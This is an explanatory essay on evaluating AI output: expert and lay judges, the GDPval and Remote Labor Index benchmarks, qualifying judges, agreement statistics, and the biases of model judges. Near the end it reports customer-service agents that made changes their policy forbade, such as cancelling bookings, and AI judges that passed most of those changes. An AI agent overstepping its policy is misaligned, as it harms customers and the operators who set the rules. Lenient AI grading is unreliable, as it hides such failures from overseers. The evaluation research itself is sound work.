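*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as people did. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time. Their scores for the system's sentences did not differ significantly from their scores for a professional translator's.

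In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) gave professional translators the same human and machine translations that crowd workers had rated as not significantly different. When the translators compared isolated sentences for accuracy, they had no significant preference either. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the human versions. Some errors, such as giving the same organisation two different names, are visible only across sentences. The lack of context therefore explains more of the parity result for accuracy than the choice of crowd workers does.

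The choice of judges still mattered. Toral and colleagues (2018) re-examined the same claim in *Attaining the Unattainable?* and found that professional translators told human and machine translations apart better than non-experts did, and agreed with one another more. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) showed professionals the full document and had them mark every error in the output of the best systems from an annual translation competition. They clearly preferred the human translations and ranked the systems quite differently from the competition's crowd workers.

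These experiments tested systems from 2018 to 2020, so they are poor evidence about current ones. Machine translation has since moved largely to language models, and the competition's organisers subtitled their 2024 report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". The objection to judging isolated sentences still applies, however good current systems are.

Lay and expert readers can also disagree about creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training in creative writing, and several AI models, to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers' verdicts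 were mixed.

The researchers then gave ChatGPT further training on an author's complete works. This time the experts preferred the AI's passages, both as imitations and as writing, and lay readers shifted in the same direction. With experts as judges, a claim that AI can match trained writers would therefore have failed in the first experiment and passed in the second, while lay judges would have left it undecided in the first. Neither experiment shows that a model can write a good book, because 450-word passages are too short to reveal problems with plot.

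### Professionals as judges: GDPval

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, is the most ambitious attempt to have professionals judge AI models on professional work. OpenAI's own models were among those tested. The benchmark's 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

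The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 years on average. They also needed a record of promotion or professional recognition, and had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI recruited more experts from the same occupations to judge the work. For 220 of the tasks, each judge read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three judges assessed each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

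At launch, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The judges rated 47.6 per cent of its work as good as the professional's or better. The paper also says that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with that figure. OpenAI has since reported scores of 70.9 per cent for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

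The judges agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement was probably about taste, because they considered layout and style as well as correctness. Claude did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so someone who cares only about correct figures could reasonably rank the models differently. Telling GPT-5 to check its work and its formatting raised its win rate by five percentage points.

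GDPval supports the claim that professionals often rate a model's work at least as highly as a single colleague's. It doesn't show that the work was good enough to use, because a judge can prefer the better of two bad reports. GDPval's requests also contain all the necessary background, which clients rarely supply.

### A reasonable client as the standard: the Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) ask whether a client would accept an AI system's work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built this benchmark from 240 freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours.

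Three judges compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. To pass, the work must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and a "reasonable client" must be likely to accept it. The judges therefore have to imagine a client, who may be more or less demanding than the one who paid for the project. The scale also has no clear rating for work that a client would accept but that is worse than the freelancer's.

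The researchers tried detailed marking schemes but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional, so they chose an overall verdict with a written explanation instead. The judges took 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but chance alone would produce most of that agreement because nearly all the work failed.

At launch in October 2025, the best system, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that within eight months the best score had risen to 15.8 per cent, for Claude Fable 5 (The Decoder gives 16.1). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3. With 240 projects, the top score is uncertain by about five points either way. The increase can't be credited to the models alone, because the newer ones also had a better harness,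 which included a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

GDPval and the freelance benchmark launched weeks apart, with best scores of 47.6 and 2.5 per cent respectively. The tasks probably explain most of the difference, since many of the freelance projects involve video, 3D models or architecture, whereas GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets. The judging also differs. GDPval's judges state a preference without knowing who did the work, while the freelance benchmark's judges know which version is the freelancer's and treat it as the standard.

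Neither benchmark can show that AI has taken over an occupation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both are well defined and fairly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team.

### Which claims each judge can settle

One of the freelance projects is to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. The Center for AI Safety describes Fable 5's ring as far better than earlier attempts, but still unprofessional on close inspection because the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded. A customer might be delighted with the picture, but a jeweller would notice the prongs. The customer is the right judge of a claim that she likes the design, while a jeweller should judge a claim that a workshop could make the ring from the 3D model.

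| Judge | Claims this judge can settle | What this judge may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credentialed specialist | The output meets the field's formal standards, e.g. the English clause has the same legal effect as the German | Practical problems, especially if the specialist no longer does the work |
| Working practitioner | A colleague could use the output without major changes | Faults that are normal practice in the trade |
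| Customer | The output does the job the customer ordered and is worth the price | Faults that take training to see |
| Person affected | The output causes a particular hardship, or leaves out something this person needs | Technical errors that have not caused harm yet |

Credentialed specialists are often working practitioners too, but when they aren't, practitioners are better judges of whether work is ready to use. For example, METR had software maintainers decide whether AI-written code could be added to their projects.

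Collins and Evans distinguish the rights of people affected by a decision from the authority of experts. The German supplier has a right to be heard, but this doesn't qualify him to say what the clause means. If he is also an expert, as the Cumbrian farmers were, the tester should consult him both as an affected party and as an expert.

### Are experts biased against machines?

Professionals who judge AI systems may later compete with them for work, which gives them a financial reason to find fault. They may also sincerely see faults in a machine's work that they would forgive in a colleague's. If so, the more a test relies on experts, the more it will underrate AI.

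There is some evidence for this. The scientists in Cumbria dismissed knowledge from outside their profession, although it came from people, not machines. Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers rated poems lower when told that an AI had written them (*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*). Those readers were not experts, so the study doesn't show that experts are especially prejudiced.

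The results of blind comparisons suggest that experts are not determined to protect their field. When GDPval launched, its judges rated nearly half of the best model's work in their own occupations at least as good as a professional's. Chakrabarty and colleagues' expert readers preferred the AI's writing once it had improved. Experts can also be strict with human work, and METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human patches. A low pass rate for an AI system is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the same judges pass human work more often.

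The obvious remedy is blinding, or hiding from the judges who or what produced each output. The tester removes names from the files, puts human and AI work into the same format and mixes them in random order. Patwardhan and colleagues did much of this but did not change the style or content, and they acknowledge that judges may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

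Rewriting the outputs to remove such clues would change the work under test, so it is better to ask the judges after each verdict whether they think a person or a machine did the work, and how sure they are. If they can't tell, prejudice against machines can hardly explain the scores. If they usually can, the tester should report that, though it will still be unclear whether they marked the work down for being machine-made or for its bad style. Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that their experts changed their minds largely because features such as clichés, which are both a sign of AI writing and a fault, had disappeared.

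Blinding can also hide useful information. In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge who knows that machines do this will open the model to check. The tester can keep the judging blind by telling the judges to open the model for every submission, including the human ones.

### A procedure for qualifying judges

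The tester should start with people who have recently done the kind of work being tested. Years of experience are a useful filter, but a lawyer who drafted contracts every week until 2015 may be a worse judge than one who started three years ago. Candidates should disclose any interest in the result, such as shares in the AI company or a business that the system might replace. An interest needn't exclude a candidate, since most practitioners have something at stake, but the panel shouldn't consist entirely of people who would gain from the same verdict.

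Next, every candidate judges the same trial set of correct and faulty work, as in the audit of an automatic check. The planted errors should resemble ones that AI systems have made, and the correct work should include unusual solutions.

Suppose the company with the German contract wants judges for a test of AI translation. Its trial for candidates has 50 clauses, of which 20 have a planted error that changes an obligation and 30 are correct. Before anyone takes the trial, the company decides that a candidate must find at least 17 of the errors and reject no more than 3 of the correct clauses to qualify. The candidates and results below are invented.

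| Candidate | Errors found (of 20) | Sound clauses rejected (of 30) | Correct verdicts | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual lawyer who drafts contracts weekly | 18 | 2 | 92% | Yes |
| Legal translator | 17 | 3 | 88% | Yes |
| Law professor who last drafted a contract 12 years ago | 15 | 2 | 86% | No |
| Buyer who speaks fluent German | 11 | 1 | 80% | No |
| Lawyer who distrusts all machine translation | 20 | 14 | 72% | No |

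The distrustful lawyer found every error, but only by rejecting nearly half of the sound clauses as well. He would have ranked first in a trial with only faulty clauses.

The choice of judge affects the reported error rate. Suppose the AI system then translates 1,000 clauses and gets 50 of them wrong, a true error rate of 5 per cent. If the judges perform as they did in the trial, the drafting lawyer will reject 45 of the faulty clauses and about 63 of the sound ones. She will report an error rate of about 11 per cent, and the distrustful lawyer will report 49 per cent.

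The buyer will report an error rate of about 6 per cent, which is the closest to the truth, but only because his mistakes happen to cancel out. He will miss about 22 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 32 sound clauses. If the system made no errors, he would still report 3 per cent. His verdicts would also be less useful than the drafting lawyer's for correcting the contracts.

The trial results can also be used to correct the reported error rate. If a judge rejects a share d of faulty clauses and a share r of sound ones, and reports an error rate of q, the estimated true rate is (q − r) / (d − r). For the drafting lawyer, this gives (0.108 − 0.067) / (0.9 − 0.067), or about 5 per cent. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of d and r, which are rough with only 20 planted errors. She caught 18 of the 20, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from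 about 68 to 99 per cent.

Some weak judges will also pass a small trial. Someone who finds only 70 per cent of errors in the long run has about an 11 per cent chance of finding at least 17 out of 20 planted errors. With 40 planted errors and a pass mark of 34, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The drafting lawyer's and the translator's results are too close to rank them, so the company should use both.

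The time judges need depends on the claim they are judging. The freelance benchmark's average evaluation time of 11.4 minutes is enough to reject a corrupted file or an 8-second video that should have lasted 8 minutes, and such faults were common at launch. It may not be enough to accept a good-looking architectural model, because the faults in better work are harder to find. Mazeika and colleagues expect to need more experienced judges and longer evaluations as the systems improve. A tester can set a time limit by letting a few judges work without one in the trial and noting when they stop finding planted errors.

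Judges' pay should not depend on their verdicts. A judge who earns a bonus for each fault will find too many, and one who hopes for more work from the developer may find too few. The company could pay a fixed fee per clause and mix in a few clauses with known answers, including some with planted errors. If a judge starts to miss those errors on the second afternoon, the company can give her a break and have someone else check the clauses she has passed since she last caught one.

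## What to do when qualified judges disagree

The drafting lawyer and the legal translator both qualified in the company's trial, but if they keep to their trial error rates and err independently, they will disagree on about 157 of the 1,000 translated clauses. The company has no better judges to turn to, and the remedy depends on why the two disagree, so it has to work out the cause.

### Four causes and their cures

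| Cause | How it shows itself | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A judge withdraws her verdict when she sees the output again | A second look, before she hears her colleague's reasons |
| Unclear criterion | The judges describe the output in the same way but give different verdicts, and the same kind of output divides them each time | Rewrite the criterion and judge every affected output again |
| Missing information | The judges say "it depends", or turn out to have assumed different facts | Supply the fact, or write the assumption into the task |
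| Difference of professional judgement or values | The judges agree on the facts and the wording, can state each other's reasons, and still disagree | Discussion may not help; record both verdicts and their reasons |

The tester should check for careless mistakes first, since they take minutes to fix. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a way to find them without knowing the right answers. Annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether their own reasons and their colleagues' made sense. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted it, but could count as real variation if that annotator still defended it, even if most others had chosen differently.

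Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, describe a disagreement caused by an unclear criterion. When eye specialists checked photographs of the retina for swelling caused by diabetes, some counted deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the protocol allowed. Looking more carefully would not have resolved their disagreement. They settled on the protocol's distance and reassessed every photograph that might be affected.

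*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides the best evidence on missing information. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 per cent of cases without uncertainty. Where medicine had no clear answer, they disagreed on only 13.4 per cent. This is encouraging, because a tester can add context but can't resolve an open medical question. But these categories explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may be slips, but the study couldn't identify them because no physician judged the same case twice. In a biopsy study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline sample twice repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

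The remaining disagreements are differences of judgement. Weber and Shaw, the lawyers who disagreed about "gross negligence", could agree on every point of German and English law and still differ on whether a buyer should sign a contract with that much uncertainty in it.

### Measuring agreement

If two judges each mark the same 100 outputs, their raw agreement is the percentage they mark the same way, with no correction for chance. The 71 per cent in GDPval is a raw agreement figure.

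| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Judge A fails | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Their raw agreement is 75 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance in the same way as the earlier example of two lawyers checking 100 clauses. Chance agreement here is 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, so

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

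A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if nearly all outputs get the same verdict. It also gives little information about why judges disagree. If Judge A alone had passed all 25 disputed outputs, kappa would barely change (to 0.53), but the pattern would show that A is more lenient. The tester should then look for a criterion that the two judges read differently.

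Weighted kappa is better than plain kappa for ordered scores, because plain kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as being as far apart as scores of 1 and 5. Its most common form penalises disagreements by the square of the distance, so a four-step gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-step gap. *MATRI* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for maternal health, used it to compare three medical experts who rated the assistant's answers. Their agreement was 0.45 on correctness but only 0.14 on the quality of communication.

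Krippendorff's alpha is useful when there are more than two judges or when some judges skipped outputs. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for both categories and scores. Researchers sometimes replace such measures with one that is easier to satisfy. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer on 92 per cent of multiple-choice items, but alpha was 0.34. The paper attributes the low alpha to oversensitivity to single responses. However, at least two of three people will often agree by chance. If three people guessed at random among four options, this would happen 62.5 per cent of the time, and with two options it would always happen.

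Many papers call a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", following the statisticians Landis and Koch. Landis and Koch themselves called these labels completely arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study that used them. Agreement labeled "substantial" can also fall short of another standard. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who marked AI answers reached an average kappa of 0.612, which is just "substantial", but their average alpha for the same verdicts was 0.598, below the 0.67 that Krippendorff considered the minimum for drawing conclusions. The level a tester needs depends on the claim. A kappa of 0.5 may be enough to show that one system is far better than another over 1,000 outputs, but not to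 certify a single contract.

### From several verdicts to one

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine verdicts. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time.

Shared errors shrink this gain. If half of each judge's errors are shared by all three, the majority is right about 87 per cent of the time. If all their errors are shared, as with lawyers who use the same glossary, it is right only 80 per cent. On outputs so hard that each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent judges does worse than one judge, at 35 per cent.

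Having a senior referee decide only the disputed outputs saves work. In the 80 per cent example, two judges disagree on 32 per cent of outputs. A referee who is no better than they are and doesn't know their reasons gives the same 89.6 per cent accuracy as a majority vote of three judges. A referee who decides 95 per cent of the disputes correctly raises accuracy to 94.4 per cent. But if the dispute is about values, the referee's seniority only determines whose values are applied.

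Discussion can correct the majority's verdict when the outnumbered judge is right. In the example, exactly one of the three judges is right on 9.6 per cent of outputs. If that judge always persuaded the others, accuracy would rise to 99.2 per cent. Real discussions won't do as well, because a confident judge who is wrong can also persuade colleagues who were right. The judges should record their verdicts before the discussion, so that readers can see who changed their minds.

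The tester can also report how many judges gave each verdict instead of combining the verdicts. This preserves the most information, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the output.

### What discussion changed in a test on eye photographs

Krause and colleagues compared majority voting with discussion on 1,813 photographs of the retina. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels, and doctors grade the damage on a five-step scale. Three retina specialists graded every photograph independently, then discussed the ones they disagreed on until they reached consensus.

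A majority vote of the specialists' first grades differed from the consensus on 113 photographs, and the consensus grade was more severe on 97 of these. By consensus, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had caught between 74 and 82 per cent of these cases, and the majority vote had caught 88.1 per cent. Of the 25 cases that the majority vote missed, 22 had a majority grade of no disease.

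Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and a specialist examined the 193 cases where their majority grade differed from the consensus. In 36 per cent, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20 per cent concerned whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. A closer look can often settle such questions.

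The choice between majority and consensus also affected the measured performance of the researchers' AI system. The table gives the system's AUC for moderate or worse disease, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen photograph showing such disease higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't.

| System | AUC by majority vote | AUC by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
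| Original model with larger images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Measured against the majority vote rather than the consensus, the original model looked slightly better and the overall improvement looked smaller. The choice of standard made more difference for detecting disease of any severity. Larger images raised the AUC by less than one per cent against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A likely reason is that a microaneurysm can occupy a single pixel or less in a small image. Larger images help a system detect these lesions, which the specialists tended to overlook at first, but the system gets no credit for detecting lesions that the standard omits.

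The consensus also has weaknesses. The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so the consensus still omits any disease that all three missed. It was also much closer to one specialist's initial grades (weighted kappa 0.91) than to the other two's (0.80 and 0.82), perhaps because that specialist saw more in the photographs or argued more persuasively.

### When discussion may not help: psychiatrists judging AI

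Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, studied experts who disagreed for a different reason. Three psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models, including GPT-5, to invented messages about mental health problems. They first spent 90 minutes practising and comparing ratings, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

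The study measures agreement by the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the judges. For a single psychiatrist, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on which quality was rated. Experts sometimes agree more. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five experts' scores, which corresponds to about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert.

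The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response was clear about the limits of AI. One of them gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their 2 and 4 gives a 3, which represents neither view.

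Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion could resolve such disagreements, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care. Their argument is convincing for the disclaimers, but less so for the study as a whole. One psychiatrist said they had to imagine who would read each response, and might imagine a different person than a colleague would. A description of the user could supply some of that missing information. It is also unclear from the study how many of the differences were slips, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once.

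### The case for keeping disagreement

Some researchers think that testers are too quick to remove disagreement. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. They disagreed about one that said that, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. That sentence only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. This disagreement is useful because it shows that the sentence is ambiguous and therefore a poor test item. Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines increased agreement but not quality, because they forced people to choose answers they didn't believe. Anyone who rewrites an unclear criterion should therefore ask the judges whether they would defend the verdicts it now produces.

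Averaging the ratings of more judges reduces noise, but it can also hide a real division among them. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether disagreement was only noise, using about 500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 50 people used a slider to show how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. The researchers fitted two statistical models to most of the ratings, one with a single peak and one that could have several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. For most pairs, the single-peak model did as well, but for many of the others, people reliably clustered around different answers.

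Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, reports that variation between people's labels affected at least 20 per cent of the data. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can be right. She thinks it is reasonable to assume a single right answer when people judge whether a picture contains a bird, but often not when they judge whether a comment is toxic. She urges researchers to publish each person's labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites similar findings for AI outputs. In two datasets of people's preferences, over 30 per cent of examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

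Aroyo and Welty's evidence supports the claim that some questions have more than one defensible answer, but they go too far when they claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". A dark spot on a photograph of the retina is either blood or dust, whatever the judges think. Aroyo and Welty themselves report that lay people were 81 per cent accurate and experts 79 per cent, which makes sense only if some answers are correct.

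Signing a contract or releasing a chatbot requires a single decision, but the judges needn't agree for someone to make it. The tester needs a rule, chosen before the verdicts come in, that reflects which mistake would be worse. Suppose again that three independent judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, on good and bad outputs alike. Under a majority vote, 10.4 per cent of bad outputs pass and 10.4 per cent of good ones fail. If a single fail is enough to block an output, only 0.8 per cent of bad outputs pass, but 48.8 per cent of good ones fail. Rejecting that many good outputs may be acceptable for replies to suicidal people, but not for restaurant suggestions. The tester can publish the rule and the individual verdicts so that readers with other priorities can apply their own rule.

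### When the right result is "not settled"

If qualified judges still disagree about whether the system solved the task after the tester has corrected any mistakes, clarified the criterion and supplied the missing information, the result is not settled.

In the kappa example, both judges passed 40 outputs and disagreed on 25, so the success rate lies between 40 and 65 per cent. If they then resolve 20 of the 25, with 12 passing and 8 failing, the range narrows to 52 to 57 per cent. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, the system has passed on these outputs whichever judge is right, and with a pass mark of 60 per cent it has failed. With a pass mark of 55 per cent, the result depends on the five outputs still in dispute. The range reflects only the judges' disagreement, and with 100 outputs, chance adds an uncertainty of about ten points either way to any claim about future work.

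The same rule applies to comparisons. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated agents with extra instructions and tools 0.39 points higher than agents without them, but the two experts' scores for the same output differed by 0.67 points on average. A gain of 0.39 could be convincing over hundreds of outputs, but this sample was small and the experts agreed no better than chance on overall quality. The gain therefore remains uncertain, and the paper rightly calls its findings exploratory.

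A developer whose system has failed might prefer a verdict of "not settled" to "failed" and look for a friendly judge to dissent. Therefore, only judges who qualified beforehand should count, a dissenting judge should have to identify the disputed output and give a reason for dissenting, and the number of rounds of discussion should be fixed in advance.

Anyone who reports that a question is "not settled" should also say what would settle it. In the psychiatrists' dispute about disclaimers, whoever is responsible for the service has to decide, after hearing from psychiatrists and patients, whether an AI must say that it is not a professional, because more ratings would not settle this. Any reader can then check whether a response includes the disclaimer.

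## Using AI models to judge, or to help people judge

Expert panels are too slow and expensive to judge thousands of outputs, but an AI model can do it cheaply. For example, Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, paid about $5 for one model's verdicts on 2,160 customer-service conversations, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. At that price, a developer can afford to have a model judge every output of every version of a system, though the verdicts may not be useful.

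### How a model judge works

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical model judge. In its 16 tasks, rebuilt from published biology studies, an AI agent analyses microscope images, for example by counting cells or tracking bacteria. A program compares the agent's files with the study's own result, and a model judge separately marks how well the agent carried out and reported the analysis.

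The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, is instructed to pass an item on concrete evidence, fail it if the evidence contradicts it, and answer "unknown" only if the evidence supports neither verdict. It then gets the items in the marking scheme two at a time. Each run has 49 to 75 items, all yes-or-no questions. The evidence consists of the agent's code, reports and activity log, cut to a fixed length, and up to eight of its figures. For each item, the judge returns a verdict, a reason and the names of the files it relied on. The score is the weighted share of passes among the items it could decide.

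Testers can easily make mistakes in choosing what evidence to show a judging model. Im also had a model check changes to customers' records before an agent made them, but the model saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation the order's status appeared at character 950, so the model kept rejecting a legitimate change on the grounds that nothing confirmed the status.

### Known biases

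A model that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4, now long obsolete, gave the same verdict on only 65 per cent of pairs after they swapped the order. To correct for this bias, evaluators can run each pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie, which takes little enough computation to do with any judge.

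The same researchers padded answers with reworded repetitions, and two of their three judges usually preferred the padded version. A more recent study, *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5.4-mini to mark AI-written answers to German law exams on ten separate qualities. Some answers ran to over 2,000 words and still got no more than half marks for depth and for applying the law to the facts. Marking qualities separately may make padding less effective, though the study didn't test this directly.

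Models can also prefer their own writing, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Nagl and colleagues checked whether this affected their ranking of 12 systems by repeating it with five other judges from several companies. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.97, so favouritism towards one company's models can't have changed the order much. The judge also agreed less with people about AI-written answers than about human-written ones, which Nagl and colleagues call the opposite of what favouritism would produce. This argument is weaker, because a judge that overrates some AI-written answers would also agree less with people about them. Comparing AI judges with one another also can't rule out a preference for AI writing that they all share.

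Of the biases in AI judges, leniency has the clearest recent evidence. Pan and colleagues' judge passed 27 per cent of the items that an expert failed, but failed only 7 per cent of those the expert passed. Two other candidate judges, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 33 and 23 per cent of the items the expert failed.

Pan and colleagues' judge also tended to accept what an agent wrote about its own work. On questions about the choice of tools and settings, it passed half of the items that the expert had failed. But when the researchers submitted a report describing a full analysis with no files to support it, the judge gave no credit for any item.

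An AI judge's strictness depends on the wording of its instructions. Im cites a 2026 study by Chou in which the attitude expressed in the prompt strongly affected how models rated code.

### A judge that agrees with itself

Im's conversations come from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change records and must follow a written policy. The benchmark's built-in scoring checks the final database and the agent's required actions against an answer key. Companies that run such agents have no answer key for real customers, so many ask a model to read the conversation and decide whether the agent succeeded. Im applied both methods to the same conversations, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

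| 2,160 conversations | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in scoring passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Built-in scoring failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The two methods agreed on 56.2 per cent of conversations. A judge that passed every conversation without reading it would have agreed on 53.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.07.

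Yet when the judge ruled twice on the same conversation, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time. Part of this consistency comes from leniency, because the judge passed so many conversations that two unrelated verdicts would have matched about 90 per cent of the time. The rest is real consistency, but repeating a judgement only reveals errors that vary between attempts. If the judge takes a polite, orderly conversation as a sign of success, it will make the same mistake every time.

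The 56.2 per cent would not count against the judge if the built-in scoring were wrong. To check the scoring, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing either method's verdict, then settled their disagreements. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 conversations. The built-in scoring matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly 81.8 per cent of the time. The judge matched them 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.8 per cent for simply passing every conversation.

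The built-in scoring is therefore a flawed reference. By the human labels, it passed about 16 per cent of the bad conversations and failed about 20 per cent of the good ones. But the judge passed about 92 per cent of the bad ones by the same labels, so errors in the built-in scoring don't explain the judge's leniency. The human labels have weaknesses too, since one annotator was the study's only author and the other worked at the same company. The two also agreed poorly on whether the agent had complied with the policy (kappa 0.31, even after they met to clarify the criterion). On that question, no method did better than answering "compliant" every time, and the study can't show which method is best.

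Im then looked at 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a booking when the policy didn't allow it. The table shows how judges did on these 11 and on the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect. The main experiment had shortened the long conversations, so the judges in the table saw the full versions.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
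|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Built-in scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Giving the weaker models the policy made no useful difference, but giving it to GPT-5.6 Sol made that model so strict that it failed most of the good conversations. Some of those 40 fails may reflect a different criterion, because the annotators had agreed to overlook missteps that the agent later corrected, and a judge reading the policy literally might count them.

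The simple rule fails a conversation if the agent changed a record when the task called for no change, or made no change when the task called for one. Its perfect score on the 11 forbidden changes is less impressive because the definition of those cases included an unexpected change. It also missed 25 conversations in which the agent was right to make a change but got the content or timing wrong. Still, the rule costs almost nothing to run, and a company could write down in advance which kinds of request should lead to a change. A model judge could then focus on whether the change was correct.

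### High agreement when failures are rare

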